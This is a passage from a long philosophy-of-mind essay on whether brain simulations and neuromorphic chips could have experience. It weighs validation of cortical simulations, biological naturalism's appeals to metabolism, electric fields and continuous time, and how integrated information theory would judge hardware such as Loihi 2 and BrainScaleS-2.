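Most of the wiring in mammal brains is also unknown. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The Fugaku simulation has about 75 times as many neurons, so no wiring diagram existed for most of them.

### Whether lifelike activity is good evidence

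Blue Brain's researchers were encouraged that their virtual cortex produced sparse firing and travelling waves, as living brains do. In *How Blue is the Sky?*, Frégnac (2021) replies that this doesn't validate the simulation, because large models produce similar patterns whatever their level of biological detail. The waves are therefore no evidence that a detailed model has the ion channels and branches right.

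Frégnac adds that even identical spike times can result from different mixtures of excitation and inhibition. Shunting inhibition doesn't change a resting neuron's voltage, because the channels it opens carry no net current at that voltage. But if these channels halve the membrane's resistance, a current that would have raised the voltage by 8 mV raises it by only 4 mV. If the neuron's threshold is 7 mV above rest, the inhibition prevents it from firing.

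A simulation could therefore match a recording of quiet neurons perfectly and still give the wrong response to the next input. It would then resemble the playback device that gives the right outputs for only one run. In 2015, Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed an imitation game in which an observer looks at recordings and tries to tell the brain from the simulation. They recommended adding a mechanism to a model only if a trained observer could detect the difference it makes. Frégnac objects that an observer who sees only spikes would miss differences like this one.

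Isbister and colleagues respond to the problem of validation by limiting what they adjust. They set the strength of synapses to match recordings from pairs of cells, and don't change it later to make the whole network behave more realistically. This leaves ten free parameters. Nine set the strength of input to different groups of neurons from parts of the brain the model leaves out, and the tenth sets how noisy this input is. With a single set of values, the model reproduced five published experiments on rodents, some of which involved stimulating or disabling particular cells. The team also reports where the model's activity differs from that of real animals.

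This is much better evidence than travelling waves, because stimulating or disabling cells tests how the parts of a network affect one another. However, the team used two of the five experiments to calibrate the model, so those two are not independent tests. The free parameters can also hide mistakes in the wiring. When the team rewired the model to follow newer data on where inhibitory neurons connect, some groups of neurons needed more outside input to fire at the rates seen in living animals. Adjusting this input can therefore make either version of the wiring match those rates.

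A model of the human cortex illustrates the same difficulty. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a network of 3.5 million neurons that represents each cortical area with a patch about a millimetre wide. The network's resting activity resembled human recordings in some respects, but only after the researchers strengthened the synapses between areas. The real synapses may be stronger than they had assumed, or the change may have compensated for something else missing from the model.

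### Why none of these is a test case for experience

These projects can show which parts of a brain's causal organization a particular ability depends on. Shuffling the connections in the fly model abolished its response to sugar, so the response depends on the wiring. The intact model reproduced the response without ion channels or the shapes of neurons, so a rough version of it doesn't seem to require those details. Chalmers would expect this of an ability that can be defined by its causes and effects, but the result provides no evidence about whether sugar tastes of anything to a fly.

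Chalmers's argument about experience applies only to a copy with the same causal organization as the brain, and none of these simulations is close to being one. Suppose that we somehow learned that the simulated fly had no experience. A functionalist could blame the missing neuropeptides, the lack of learning or the silence of the neurons at rest, so the discovery wouldn't show that organization is insufficient. (It is a separate question whether some of the missing processes matter for experience in themselves, and not just for their effects on other neurons.)

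If the simulated fly had experiences, we would have no way to find out. Human subjects can describe what they see, but flies and mice can't. Scientists also disagree about whether flies feel anything, so there is no agreed experience in the original fly to look for in the simulation. The simulated mouse cortex has no senses or body, so it can't show even the behaviour that makes people think mice feel pain.

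More data would bring the simulations closer to real brains, but wouldn't settle the dispute between functionalists and IIT's proponents about whether consciousness depends on the hardware.

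## Whether experience depends on metabolism, electric fields or continuous time

Most brain simulations leave out the chemistry that keeps neurons alive and the electric fields around them. Biological naturalists think experience may depend on features like these. If they are right, a program could reproduce every spike in a brain without having any experience.

### Why life might matter

Seth defines biological naturalism as the view that only living things can be conscious, though some living things may not be. He doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based. The subtitle of his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) calls consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation".

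Part of Seth's case is that brains have nothing like the division between software and hardware. He writes that with brains it is "hard and perhaps impossible to separate what they do from what they are". Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on different machines. In a brain, activity alters the synapses that carry it, chemicals drift between cells, and every neuron constantly repairs itself.

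What a silicon chip does can also be hard to separate from what it is, as one of Seth's examples shows. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Nobody thinks these chips are conscious. So inseparability makes it harder to copy a brain in another material, but it doesn't show that experience depends on the brain's material.

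Seth makes that connection with a longer argument:

1. The brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses, and what we perceive is its best guess about what causes them.
2. Some predictions are about the inside of the body, such as the heart rate. The brain uses them mainly to control the body, which is why emotions feel good or bad.
3. This control keeps the organism alive.
4. Each cell also keeps itself alive, by continually rebuilding its own parts and boundary. Biologists call this autopoiesis. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars and not itself.
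5. There is no level at which living stops and a separate program begins, so experience probably depends on the living process all the way down.

Steps 2 and 3 may explain why so much of human experience is about the body. Step 5 claims much more, because knowing what a process is for doesn't tell us what materials can carry it out. Seth himself thinks it is easier to defend the view that we can understand consciousness only by considering that we are alive than the view that consciousness depends on living material.

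The philosopher Ned Block asks a similar question in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), and he explained his answer on Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape. Block distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. Gears and electrical relays can both add, so they are different realizers of the same role. Block suspects that consciousness may need a particular kind of realizer.

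Unlike Seth, Block thinks the mechanism matters, not the material. He can imagine neurons that work the same way with different ions. His main candidate is the brain's mixture of electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them. He points out that comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest branch of the animal family tree, have an almost purely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. Their branch never produced complex animals like those with chemical synapses. But chemical synapses may just have made learning easier, in which case this history isn't evidence about experience. Block doesn't claim to have strong evidence, and gives even odds on whether consciousness depends on computation or on the mechanisms underlying it.

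### Metabolism

Metabolism is the set of chemical reactions through which a cell obtains energy and rebuilds itself. In a neuron, structures called mitochondria use oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. The neuron uses much of this energy to pump ions back across its membrane after each signal.

Human consciousness needs a supply of energy. In 1943, Ralph Rossen and colleagues used an inflatable cuff around the neck to stop the blood flow to volunteers' brains, and the volunteers lost consciousness within about 5 to 11 seconds. But a computer also stops when it loses power, so a biological naturalist needs evidence that metabolism does more than supply energy.

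There is good evidence that metabolism affects signalling in neurons. Some potassium channels open when ATP runs low, which makes a neuron less likely to fire. In fruit flies, certain neurons that promote sleep fire more when harmful by-products of metabolism called reactive oxygen species build up. Seth cites a 2023 paper by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who propose that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from these by-products. He concludes that a neuron's spikes can't be separated from its metabolism.

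Chintaluri and Vogels made their case mainly with computer models. They added the cell's energy supply to simulated neurons and reproduced changes in firing that other researchers had recorded in flies. Their work gives a good reason to include metabolism in a simulation and shows one way to do it.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith looks for the basis of experience in "metabolically situated cognitive processes". He emphasizes that metabolism happens at the nanometre scale, where water molecules constantly knock proteins about and cells make use of this random motion. A machine with larger, more rigid parts could copy the outline of metabolism but would work quite differently. This describes well how cells differ from machines, but it doesn't explain why the difference should matter to experience.

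Seth tries to explain this with the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory measures how surprising a sensory signal s is by −ln p(s), where p(s) is the signal's probability according to the organism's model of the world. A body temperature with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Organisms stay alive by avoiding states that would be very surprising for them. They can't calculate surprise directly, but they can reduce a quantity that is never smaller than it:

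F = −ln p(s) + D

D is the gap between the organism's estimate of what caused the signal and the best possible estimate, and it is never negative. Under some simplifying assumptions, a brain that reduces its prediction errors also reduces F, the variational free energy.

Chemists use "free energy" to mean something else, the energy a reaction makes available for work. Living cells need a steady supply of it. Seth suggests that the two kinds of free energy are in some sense physically the same, so that perception and metabolism are a single process. He notes that scientists still disagree about this.

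Prediction and energy use are physically linked, but only loosely. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so better predictions could in principle save energy. But by a common estimate, a single spike and its effects at the synapses use about 700 million molecules of ATP, or roughly 6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. This is about 20 billion times the minimum for erasing one bit, so a brain's energy use is a very poor guide to how much information it erases.

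A program can also reduce free energy without keeping itself alive. One commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* argues that the free energy principle should therefore make us more willing to believe that language models are conscious. Seth would reply that such a program is only an abstract version of what happens in a living body. That may be true, but the reply assumes that the living version is the one that matters for consciousness.

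The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria. Mice with a defect in a mitochondrial enzyme called complex I need much less anaesthetic gas than normal mice, which supports his proposal. But the defect has a similar effect when researchers restrict it to neurons that release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, and the gas weakens these neurons' synapses at lower doses than usual. A functionalist can therefore say that the mice lose consciousness because their neurons stop communicating.

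### Electric fields

When ions flow into and out of neurons, they also create currents in the fluid outside. The voltage then differs slightly from one place to another, and the electric field is the voltage difference per unit of distance. In a field of 1 millivolt per millimetre (mV/mm), two points a millimetre apart differ by 1 mV. For a current I that spreads out evenly from a point, the field at a distance r is

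E = I/(4πσr²)

where σ is how well the tissue conducts electricity. With a current of one billionth of an ampere and a typical σ of 0.3 siemens per metre, the field 0.05 mm away is about 0.1 mV/mm. Currents flowing into and out of the same cell partly cancel, but the fields can add up when many cells lie side by side and act together.

In 2010, Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick measured electric fields of about 2 to 4 mV/mm in the visual cortex of ferrets during slow waves of activity. They applied artificial fields to slices of ferret cortex that were producing similar waves. Fields as weak as 0.5 mV/mm influenced the timing of the waves. They also calculated the field that the slice's own activity would produce in a whole brain, and applied it in real time. This strengthened the rhythm, while applying the opposite field weakened it.

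In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues tested how electric fields affect single neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage inside a neuron by less than 0.5 mV, far too little to make a resting neuron fire. But neurons that were already firing tended to fire in time with the field, especially when it fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

Such a small change can matter because it can bring a spike forward or delay it. A field of 1 mV/mm typically shifts the voltage in the body of a large cortical neuron by 0.1 to 0.3 mV. Suppose the shift is 0.2 mV and other inputs are raising the voltage by 0.1 mV per millisecond. The neuron then reaches its threshold

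0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 milliseconds

earlier than it would have without the field.

In 2019, Dominique Durand's group cut a slice of mouse hippocampus in two and placed the pieces back together. A slow wave of activity still crossed the cut, although no synapse connected the two sides. It stopped crossing when the researchers moved the pieces further apart. This is strong evidence that electric fields can carry activity between neurons in a slice, but the experiment didn't measure how often they do so in an intact brain.

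Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist, thinks consciousness is located in the brain's electromagnetic field. Neurons are separate cells, but their fields merge into one, which he thinks explains why experience is unified. He identifies consciousness with the part of the field that influences the neurons controlling our actions, so on his theory the field can affect what we say. According to the summary of Godfrey-Smith's article *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, consciousness comes from rhythmic electrical oscillations across the membranes of living brain cells, which artificial hardware is unlikely to be able to reproduce.

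The physical unity of a field doesn't explain the unity of experience. The Earth's magnetic field is also a single field, and a brain's field doesn't end at the skull. McFadden has to explain why one region of a field forms a single subject, much as IIT needs a rule for where a conscious system ends.

Experiments from the 1950s also count against the idea that perception depends on the exact shape of the field. Some psychologists then believed that seeing a shape involved a matching pattern of current in the visual cortex. Karl Lashley and colleagues placed gold foil, which conducts electricity very well, on the visual cortex of monkeys and inserted gold pins into it. Roger Sperry's group inserted metal wires or insulating plates of mica into the visual cortex of cats. The animals could still tell visual patterns apart. The implants must have distorted the field nearby, so recognizing patterns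 doesn't depend on its fine details. The experiments don't rule out a role for the broader field, and the animals couldn't describe how things looked.

Lane's theory involves a different kind of field, the one across the inner membrane of a mitochondrion. The voltage across this membrane is about 150 mV and the membrane is about 5 nanometres thick, so the field inside it is around 30 million mV/mm. Lane suggests that the fields mitochondria produce may influence synapses and firing, and perhaps the signals that doctors record from the scalp. But ions in the surrounding fluid gather at the membrane and largely cancel a steady field within about a nanometre, so Lane would need to show that a changing part of the field reaches far enough to have these effects.

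### Continuous time

The voltage in a real neuron passes through every value between two levels, whereas a digital simulation jumps from one stored number to the next. Seth points out that computation in Alan Turing's sense specifies only the order of the steps, not how long they take. Someone could pause a simulated brain for a year between two steps, and the computation would be the same.

Timing matters to brains. People can tell which side a sound comes from when it reaches one ear only about 10 microseconds before the other. Highfield reports that a team at MIT, in a recent review, propose that the brain calculates by letting waves of activity interfere with one another. If so, a continuous physical process would do work that a digital computer does with many separate operations.

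Milinkovic and Aru, in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, use this kind of evidence to argue for a position between functionalism and biological naturalism. They accept that brains compute, but think biological computation is a special kind that combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and fields. In their view, processes in molecules, cells and whole networks shape one another, and the need to save energy shapes them all. *Why consciousness can’t be reduced to code* calls this view "biological computationalism" and rejects the idea that the mind is software running on neural hardware.

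This is a plausible account of why brains are so efficient. It doesn't follow that a digital machine can't reproduce what they do, because noise limits how much detail a neuron can use. The random motion of charge makes the voltage across a membrane fluctuate, typically by

√(kT/C)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C how much charge the membrane holds per volt. At body temperature, with a C of 100 picofarads, this is about 6.5 millionths of a volt. Double-precision numbers can store such a neuron's voltage with an error nearly a trillion times smaller. The random opening and closing of ion channels adds more noise still.

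A simulation can include random noise, which would also keep rounding errors from trapping it in a short cycle. It would never follow exactly the same course as a particular brain, but a brain restarted from the same state wouldn't repeat its own course either, because the noise would be different. To show that a digital simulation must fail, Highfield would need evidence that experience depends on details smaller than the noise.

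A biological naturalist could say that continuity matters in itself, however small the steps of a digital simulation are. But the voltages in a digital chip also change continuously, so the claim must be that the computation itself has to use continuous changes, as it does in analogue electronics. A non-living analogue machine could meet that requirement. This supports the complaint in Kleiner's commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

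On the Mindscape podcast, Carroll suggested that cells experience the passage of time and language models do not, and Block agreed that experience is intrinsically temporal. But an experience that seems to last a second doesn't have to take a second to produce. If a simulated brain had experiences and ran a thousand times slower than a biological one, a simulated melody might still sound normal to it, because its memories and expectations would be slowed by the same factor.

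### If the missing process changes what neurons do

The measured effects of fields and metabolism put biological naturalists in a difficult position, because a simulation can include them. To add a field to the integrate-and-fire model, for example, a programmer needs only one more term:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI + pE

E is the strength of the electric field along the neuron, and p is how much the neuron's steady-state voltage shifts per unit of field. If p is 0.2 mV for each mV/mm, a field of 1 mV/mm shifts that voltage by 0.2 mV. The program can calculate E from the currents of all the other simulated neurons. It can include the effect of ATP by adding a potassium current that grows as the ATP supply falls.

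Some effects are much easier to simulate than to build into an artificial neuron. Seth mentions nitric oxide, an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. This gas passes through cell membranes and can affect neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released it. A silicon replacement for one neuron would have to detect the real gas at an impractical number of places. A simulation of the whole brain could instead calculate the gas's concentration at each point on a grid, as a weather model does with humidity.

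If a simulation includes the effects of electric fields and metabolism accurately enough, the simulated neurons will fire as real ones do, and the simulated person will say the same things about their experience as the original person would. A functionalist can therefore accept the results of every experiment on fields and metabolism and conclude only that current simulations leave too much out.

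If some process in the brain made no difference to what any neuron does, people without it would still say that red looks vivid and that pain hurts, and biological naturalists would still make the same arguments. If experience depended on such a process, it would be hard to see how people's reports could reflect their experience. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about Block's paper, raises this problem by asking how a special realizer could affect behaviour without going through known mechanisms.

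Block describes a genetic condition that might make people's experience of color differ greatly without changing what they say. The eye has separate types of cone cell that respond best to long and medium wavelengths of light, and some people may inherit two genetic changes that swap the pigments between these types. They would call tomatoes red and grass green like everyone else, but if the rest of their visual system treated the cones in the usual way, red things might look to them as green things look to others. Nobody knows whether this happens. Even if it does, it wouldn't show that experience can depend on something that leaves the neurons unaffected, because a tomato would produce different signals in these people's neurons.

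Biological naturalists have a better answer: calculating the effects of a process is different from undergoing it. In Block's example, a computer can calculate how a liquid turns into a crystal, but nothing in the computer freezes. Likewise, the E in the equation above is a number in memory, and the field it describes isn't present in the computer. The computer has its own fields, but their shape depends on its circuits, not on the simulated brain.

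This answer also explains how people's reports could reflect their experience. A thermometer in boiling water reads 100 °C because the water is hot, but a simulated thermometer can show the same reading with nothing hot near it. Similarly, if experience consists partly in an electric field, the field helps to cause what a person says by affecting their neurons. In the simulation, a number has the same effect on the simulated neurons, so the simulation would produce the same words without an experience causing them.

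So it is consistent to say that a process affects neurons, that a simulation can include its effects, and that the simulation still lacks experience. But this consistency doesn't give us a reason to believe that the simulation lacks experience. A simulated brain also lacks the original's weight, smell and pink colour, and nobody thinks these matter to experience. Schilling and Krauss accept that simulated metabolism is physically different from real metabolism, but point out that this difference alone doesn't show that consciousness needs biology. The blog post sums up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's reaction to Block's paper as "Where's the mechanism?" In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel similarly complains that it isn't always clear which property biological naturalists think computers lack, or why it matters.

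Biological naturalists can reply that functionalists haven't explained why organization should produce experience either. Block argues that we can judge whether other beings are conscious only by how much they resemble us, and that we don't know which resemblances count. An advanced AI may be a better candidate for consciousness than an insect if computation matters most, but a worse one if the underlying biology does.

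*The Boys are Fighting*, an essay that attacks Seth's view, argues that research on animals already favours function. Scientists attribute pain to octopuses because of their behaviour and how their nervous systems respond, even though those nervous systems are organized very differently from ours. But octopuses also have living neurons, ion channels and chemical synapses. The example shows that consciousness probably doesn't require a brain laid out like ours, which Seth and Block can both accept.

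Blocking the electric field in volunteers' brains wouldn't settle whether experience depends on the field, because the volunteers' reports could change only if some neurons fired differently. Disabling silent neurons would be inconclusive for the same reason.

Experiments can still show how much detail a simulation needs. Seth describes new methods for testing whether one level of a system is causally closed, meaning that knowing more about the levels below wouldn't improve predictions about it. If spikes and synapses are closed in this sense, a simulation could leave out metabolism and fields without losing accuracy. The experiments on brain slices suggest they aren't completely closed. But finding out what influences the brain's activity wouldn't show whether a simulated influence would have the same effect on experience as a real one.

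Seth hopes to make progress another way, by explaining particular features of experience. He compares this with the history of biology, where life came to seem less mysterious as scientists explained what living things do. If facts about metabolism were better than facts about neural signals at predicting how an experience feels, that would be a reason to think metabolism is part of the experience. His best example so far is the explanation that emotions feel good or bad because they help regulate the body. This explains emotions by what they do, so a functionalist can accept it too.

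## Neuromorphic hardware that shares some of the brain's physics

Biological naturalists object that a computer only calculates what ion channels and electric fields do. But engineers have built chips that physically reproduce some of what a neuron does. Charge collects on a wire, the voltage rises, and when it is high enough, the circuit produces a pulse. Engineers call these chips neuromorphic, although they also use the word for many digital chips that only calculate the voltage.

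### Transistors and ion channels

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, noticed that transistors and nerve membranes control current in a similar way. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he used the word "neuromorphic" for systems organized on the same principles as the nervous system and built from devices that perform the same basic operations.

In a digital chip, a transistor works as a switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns the current through the transistor on or off. But a small current still flows when the gate voltage is below the threshold for switching on, and this current grows exponentially with the voltage:

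I ≈ I₀ exp(κV/U_T)

V is the gate voltage, I₀ is the current when V is zero, and κ is the fraction of the gate voltage that takes effect inside the transistor, typically about 0.7. U_T is the temperature expressed as a voltage, about 25 mV at room temperature. With these values, raising the gate voltage by 82 mV makes the current ten times larger.

The current grows this way because electrons must cross an energy barrier to get through the transistor. Heat gives them random energies, and the number with enough energy to cross falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Each extra millivolt on the gate lowers the barrier by the same amount and so multiplies the current by the same factor.

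A neuron's fatty membrane is also an energy barrier, because the ions in the surrounding water can't easily enter it. Mead compared graphs in which the current through ion channels, the signal that crosses a synapse and the current through a transistor all rise exponentially with voltage over part of their range. Diorio, an engineer at the University of Washington, adds that transistors work with populations of electrons and neurons with populations of ion channels.

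Transistors and ion channels follow the same statistical law for crossing energy barriers with the help of heat, but their mechanisms differ. The voltage on a transistor's gate lowers the barrier that the electrons themselves cross. The voltage across a neuron's membrane moves charged parts of a channel protein, which opens a pore that ions flow through. The channels are also far more sensitive to voltage. In Hodgkin and Huxley's squid experiments, about 9 mV was enough to increase the sodium conductance tenfold. The conductance stops rising exponentially once most of the channels are open, and sodium channels then close by themselves, which transistors don't do.

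Mead was mainly interested in efficiency. He estimated that a digital computer of the time switched about 10,000 transistors to perform one operation, because it reduced each transistor's behaviour to a 1 or a 0 and then rebuilt addition and multiplication from logic gates. He proposed using the transistors' physics directly to compute. He saw no mysterious ingredient in the nervous system that electronics couldn't emulate, but he was writing about information processing, not experience. He also pointed out that the nervous system represents its state with chemical concentrations as well as electrical charge.

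### One spike in a silicon neuron

A simple silicon neuron needs only a capacitor, which stores charge, and a few transistors. Suppose that three synapse circuits send currents of 20, 20 and 10 picoamperes (pA, trillionths of an ampere) into the same wire. The wire then carries 50 pA, because charge can't disappear where the currents meet. The current charges a capacitor of 1 picofarad while another transistor, the leak, drains 10 pA. The voltage therefore rises at

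(50 − 10) × 10⁻¹² ÷ 10⁻¹² = 40 volts per second,

or 40 mV per millisecond. If an amplifier switches when the voltage reaches 500 mV, it will do so after 12.5 milliseconds. The amplifier's output jumps, which is the spike, and turns on a transistor that empties the capacitor. The voltage falls back to zero, the amplifier switches off, and charge begins to collect again. If the input stays the same and the reset is very quick, the circuit fires about 80 times a second.

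| Step | Living neuron | Analogue silicon neuron | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding inputs | Ions entering at many synapses change the charge on the membrane | Currents meet on a wire | A processor adds numbers |
| Storing the total | The membrane keeps charges apart | A capacitor keeps charges apart | Memory holds a number that represents the voltage |
| Leaking | Ions flow through open channels | Electrons flow through a transistor | The program subtracts an amount |
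| Firing | Sodium enters and raises the voltage, which opens more sodium channels | An amplifier switches | The program compares the number with a threshold and records a spike |
| Resetting | Sodium channels close and potassium flows out | A transistor empties the capacitor | The program replaces the number |

The silicon neuron is more like the rotating tank of water than a weather forecast. Charge really accumulates in it, and the voltage passes through every value between zero and 500 mV. A processor running the software also has continuous voltages, but none of them has to rise when the calculated voltage rises.

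The amplifier is still a shortcut, because it makes the circuit fire at a set voltage, much as a programmer's rule does. *A Bio-Physically Inspired Silicon Neuron* (Farquhar and Hasler, 2005) models the ion channels instead. The sodium channel consists of four transistors and two capacitors, and the potassium channel of two transistors and one capacitor. One more capacitor represents the membrane. These artificial channels interact to produce the spike, as in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, and the circuit runs at the speed of a living neuron.

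Working below threshold magnifies the small differences that exist between any two transistors, because the current depends exponentially on the gate voltage. If one transistor's threshold is 10 mV lower than another's, the same gate voltage produces a current exp(0.7 × 10/25) ≈ 1.3 times as large. Two copies of the same silicon neuron can therefore fire at quite different rates. Mead concluded that such circuits would have to adapt to their own irregularities, as nervous systems do.

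### Digital chips that calculate neurons

Intel's Loihi 2, introduced in 2021, is one of the best-known neuromorphic chips, but it is entirely digital. It can hold about a million neurons and 120 million synapses, divided among 128 cores. Each core stores the voltages of up to 8,192 neurons as whole numbers and uses the same circuits to update one neuron after another. When a neuron's voltage passes its threshold, its core sends a message to the cores that hold the neurons that neuron connects to.

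Unlike an ordinary computer, the chip keeps each core's memory beside its processing circuits and does little where there are no spikes, which saves energy. In 2024, Intel assembled 1,152 of these chips into a system called Hala Point, which has up to 1.15 billion neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. But the chips still calculate each neuron's leak by subtraction.

SpiNNaker 2, from Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester, is even closer to an ordinary computer. Each chip contains 152 small ARM processors, from the family used in mobile phones, which run neuron models as software. A machine in Dresden has more than five million of these processors. The brain-like part is the network, which carries huge numbers of very short messages between them.

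### An analogue chip that runs a thousand times faster

BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 neurons, each with its own analogue circuit. A neuron's voltage is a real voltage on a capacitor and follows a more elaborate version of the integrate-and-fire equation. Each neuron circuit collects current from 256 synapse circuits, so the chip has about 131,000 synapses.

These circuits run about 1,000 times faster than a brain. A membrane response that takes 20 milliseconds in a living neuron takes 20 microseconds in the circuit, and the chip can go through a day of neural activity in 86 seconds. A slower chip would be harder to build because the capacitors are so small relative to the currents. The ratios between the different times, such as how quickly a synapse acts compared with how quickly the membrane leaks, have to stay the same, much as the Rossby number has to match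 in a tank of water.

BrainScaleS-2 is also partly digital. Digital memory stores the strength of each synapse, and a spike leaves its neuron as a digital message that identifies its source. Digital settings also correct for differences between transistors. The chip's combination of spikes and continuously changing voltages fits part of what Milinkovic and Aru call biological computation, but the chip has nothing like the molecular processes that they think help shape brain activity.

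### Artificial neurons with moving ions

Most chips compute by moving only electrons. Some newer devices also use ions, in components called memristors. A memristor's resistance depends on the currents that have already passed through it, so it can act as a memory.

In an October 2025 paper in *Nature Electronics*, Joshua Yang's group at the University of Southern California described an artificial neuron made of one memristor, one transistor and one resistor. The memristor contains silver in an insulating layer between two electrodes. When the voltage is high enough, silver ions move through the layer and form a thin conducting thread, and the current suddenly rises. When the voltage drops, the silver disperses, the thread breaks, and the device can fire again. The movement of ions helps produce both the threshold and the reset. By stacking the parts, the group could fit a neuron into roughly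 the area of a single transistor.

Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had reported another memristor neuron in *Nature Communications* a month earlier. It uses protein nanowires made by the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, which help the silver thread form at a much lower voltage than usual. The device produces spikes of about a tenth of a volt, as living neurons do, whereas most earlier artificial neurons needed around ten times as much.

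These devices move ions and operate at the voltages of living neurons, but their ions serve a different function. In a living neuron, sodium flows in because there is more of it outside the cell, and pumps that run on ATP maintain that difference. A neuron is therefore like a battery that constantly recharges itself. In the memristor, an outside power supply drives silver through a solid to open a path for electrons. The proteins in Yao's device come from a living thing, but they aren't alive and don't repair themselves.

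### Connections with living cells

Artificial neurons can also exchange signals with living ones. In 2020, researchers connected a rat neuron in Padua to silicon neurons in Zurich through memristors in Southampton, which served as the synapses. One silicon neuron sent its spikes over the internet to a memristor. The memristor's resistance set how strongly equipment in Padua stimulated the rat neuron. The rat neuron's spikes went through a second memristor to another silicon neuron. Earlier activity changed the memristors' resistance, so the links could strengthen or weaken as synapses do.

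Yao's group connected its low-voltage device to living heart muscle cells and found it could respond to the cells' signals in real time. The device's voltage already matched the cells', so the signals needed no amplification.

Neurons usually signal to each other with chemicals, and at least one artificial neuron can too. In 2022, Ting Wang and colleagues described in *Nature Electronics* a device that detects dopamine with a carbon electrode. The signal changes the state of a memristor, which controls a heater, and the heat makes a gel release dopamine. The group used the device to exchange dopamine with cultured rat cells. This is a small step towards the chips that Chalmers imagined, which release the same chemicals as the neurons they replace. But the device handles only one chemical and is far from being able to replace a neuron with thousands of synapses.

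| Device | Causal organization | Continuous dynamics | Ion movement | Metabolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, SpiNNaker 2 | The pattern of connections and spikes, produced by processors that many neurons share | No; the stored voltages change in steps | None | None |
| BrainScaleS-2 | The same kind of pattern in up to 512 neurons, each with its own circuit; shared digital links carry the spikes | Yes, in membranes and synapses, about 1,000 times faster | None | None |
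| Silver memristor neurons | Threshold, spike and reset in single neurons | Yes | Silver in a solid, not sodium and potassium in water | None |
| Artificial neurons linked to living cells | A few links between artificial and living parts | Yes in the living cells; in the artificial part, if it is analogue | Normal in the living cells | Only in the living cells |

### Why layout matters to integrated information theory

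IIT's proponents have long said that such chips might be conscious even though ordinary computers are not. Koch told Communications of the ACM that neuromorphic or quantum computers could in principle have much more integrated information than standard chips. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met all of IIT's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's.

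A chip can be neuromorphic without meeting that demanding condition. On Loihi 2, thousands of neurons share the circuits that update them, so one neuron's influence on another passes through a bottleneck, as it did in the 117-unit computer. IIT would therefore give much the same reason to doubt that a brain simulation was conscious whether it ran on Loihi 2 or a laptop.

BrainScaleS-2 is a harder case. Each of its neurons has 256 synapse circuits, giving it far more inputs than a transistor in an ordinary processor. The stored strength of a synapse also determines how much current flows, so changing it to zero stops one neuron from affecting another. In the 117-unit computer, by contrast, a new program left the causal structure almost unchanged.

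However, the neurons still share the links that carry their spikes. Giving every neuron its own wire to every other one would take 512 × 511 = 261,632 wires, which are hard to arrange on a flat surface. Shared links are enough because electronics is fast. If each neuron fired at a rate equivalent to 10 spikes a second in a brain, all 512 would together produce about 5 million spikes a second, which a digital link can carry one after another. Sharing links makes little difference to what the network does, but it could greatly change Φ. IIT might imply that each neuron circuit is well integrated but the network as a whole is not. Checking this would be extremely hard, because even 512 units form about 10¹⁵⁴ different groups.

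Memristors might help, because the same part stores a connection's strength and carries the signal. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From cacophony to hierarchy* and conclude that physical causal integration is more likely in neuromorphic hardware. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical: outward behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism in its environment. Moving a program from a laptop to a neuromorphic chip without changing what it computed would leave behaviour and computation the same, so the move would matter only to someone who thinks one of the other levels is critical.

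In a talk called *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch made the stronger claim that building human-level consciousness requires neuromorphic computers. IIT doesn't seem to imply this, because it requires integration, not resemblance to neurons. Its proponents accept that a large grid of plain logic gates could be conscious, and Koch's own mention of quantum computers also suggests that resemblance to neurons isn't necessary. Brains are our best example of a highly integrated system, so copying their layout is a sensible strategy, but an analogue chip with realistic neurons and badly arranged wiring could have a lower Φ than a digital chip with no neurons.

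### Why a functionalist may prefer the software

Computational functionalists think the capacitor makes no difference in principle. A rising voltage in BrainScaleS-2 makes a spike more likely, just as a rising stored number in a good simulation makes a simulated spike more likely. If the simulation also includes the chip's noise and the differences between its transistors, the two will respond to inputs in the same range of ways. If experience depends on this causal organization, then either both the chip and the simulation have experience or neither does.

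Functionalists should therefore ask how much of the brain's organization a system reproduces, and today's neuromorphic chips reproduce little of it. BrainScaleS-2 has 512 fairly simple neurons, while the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had millions of much more detailed ones. A functionalist has more reason to think that an improved version of the Fugaku simulation might be conscious than that BrainScaleS-2 might be. A proponent of IIT could rank them the other way round.

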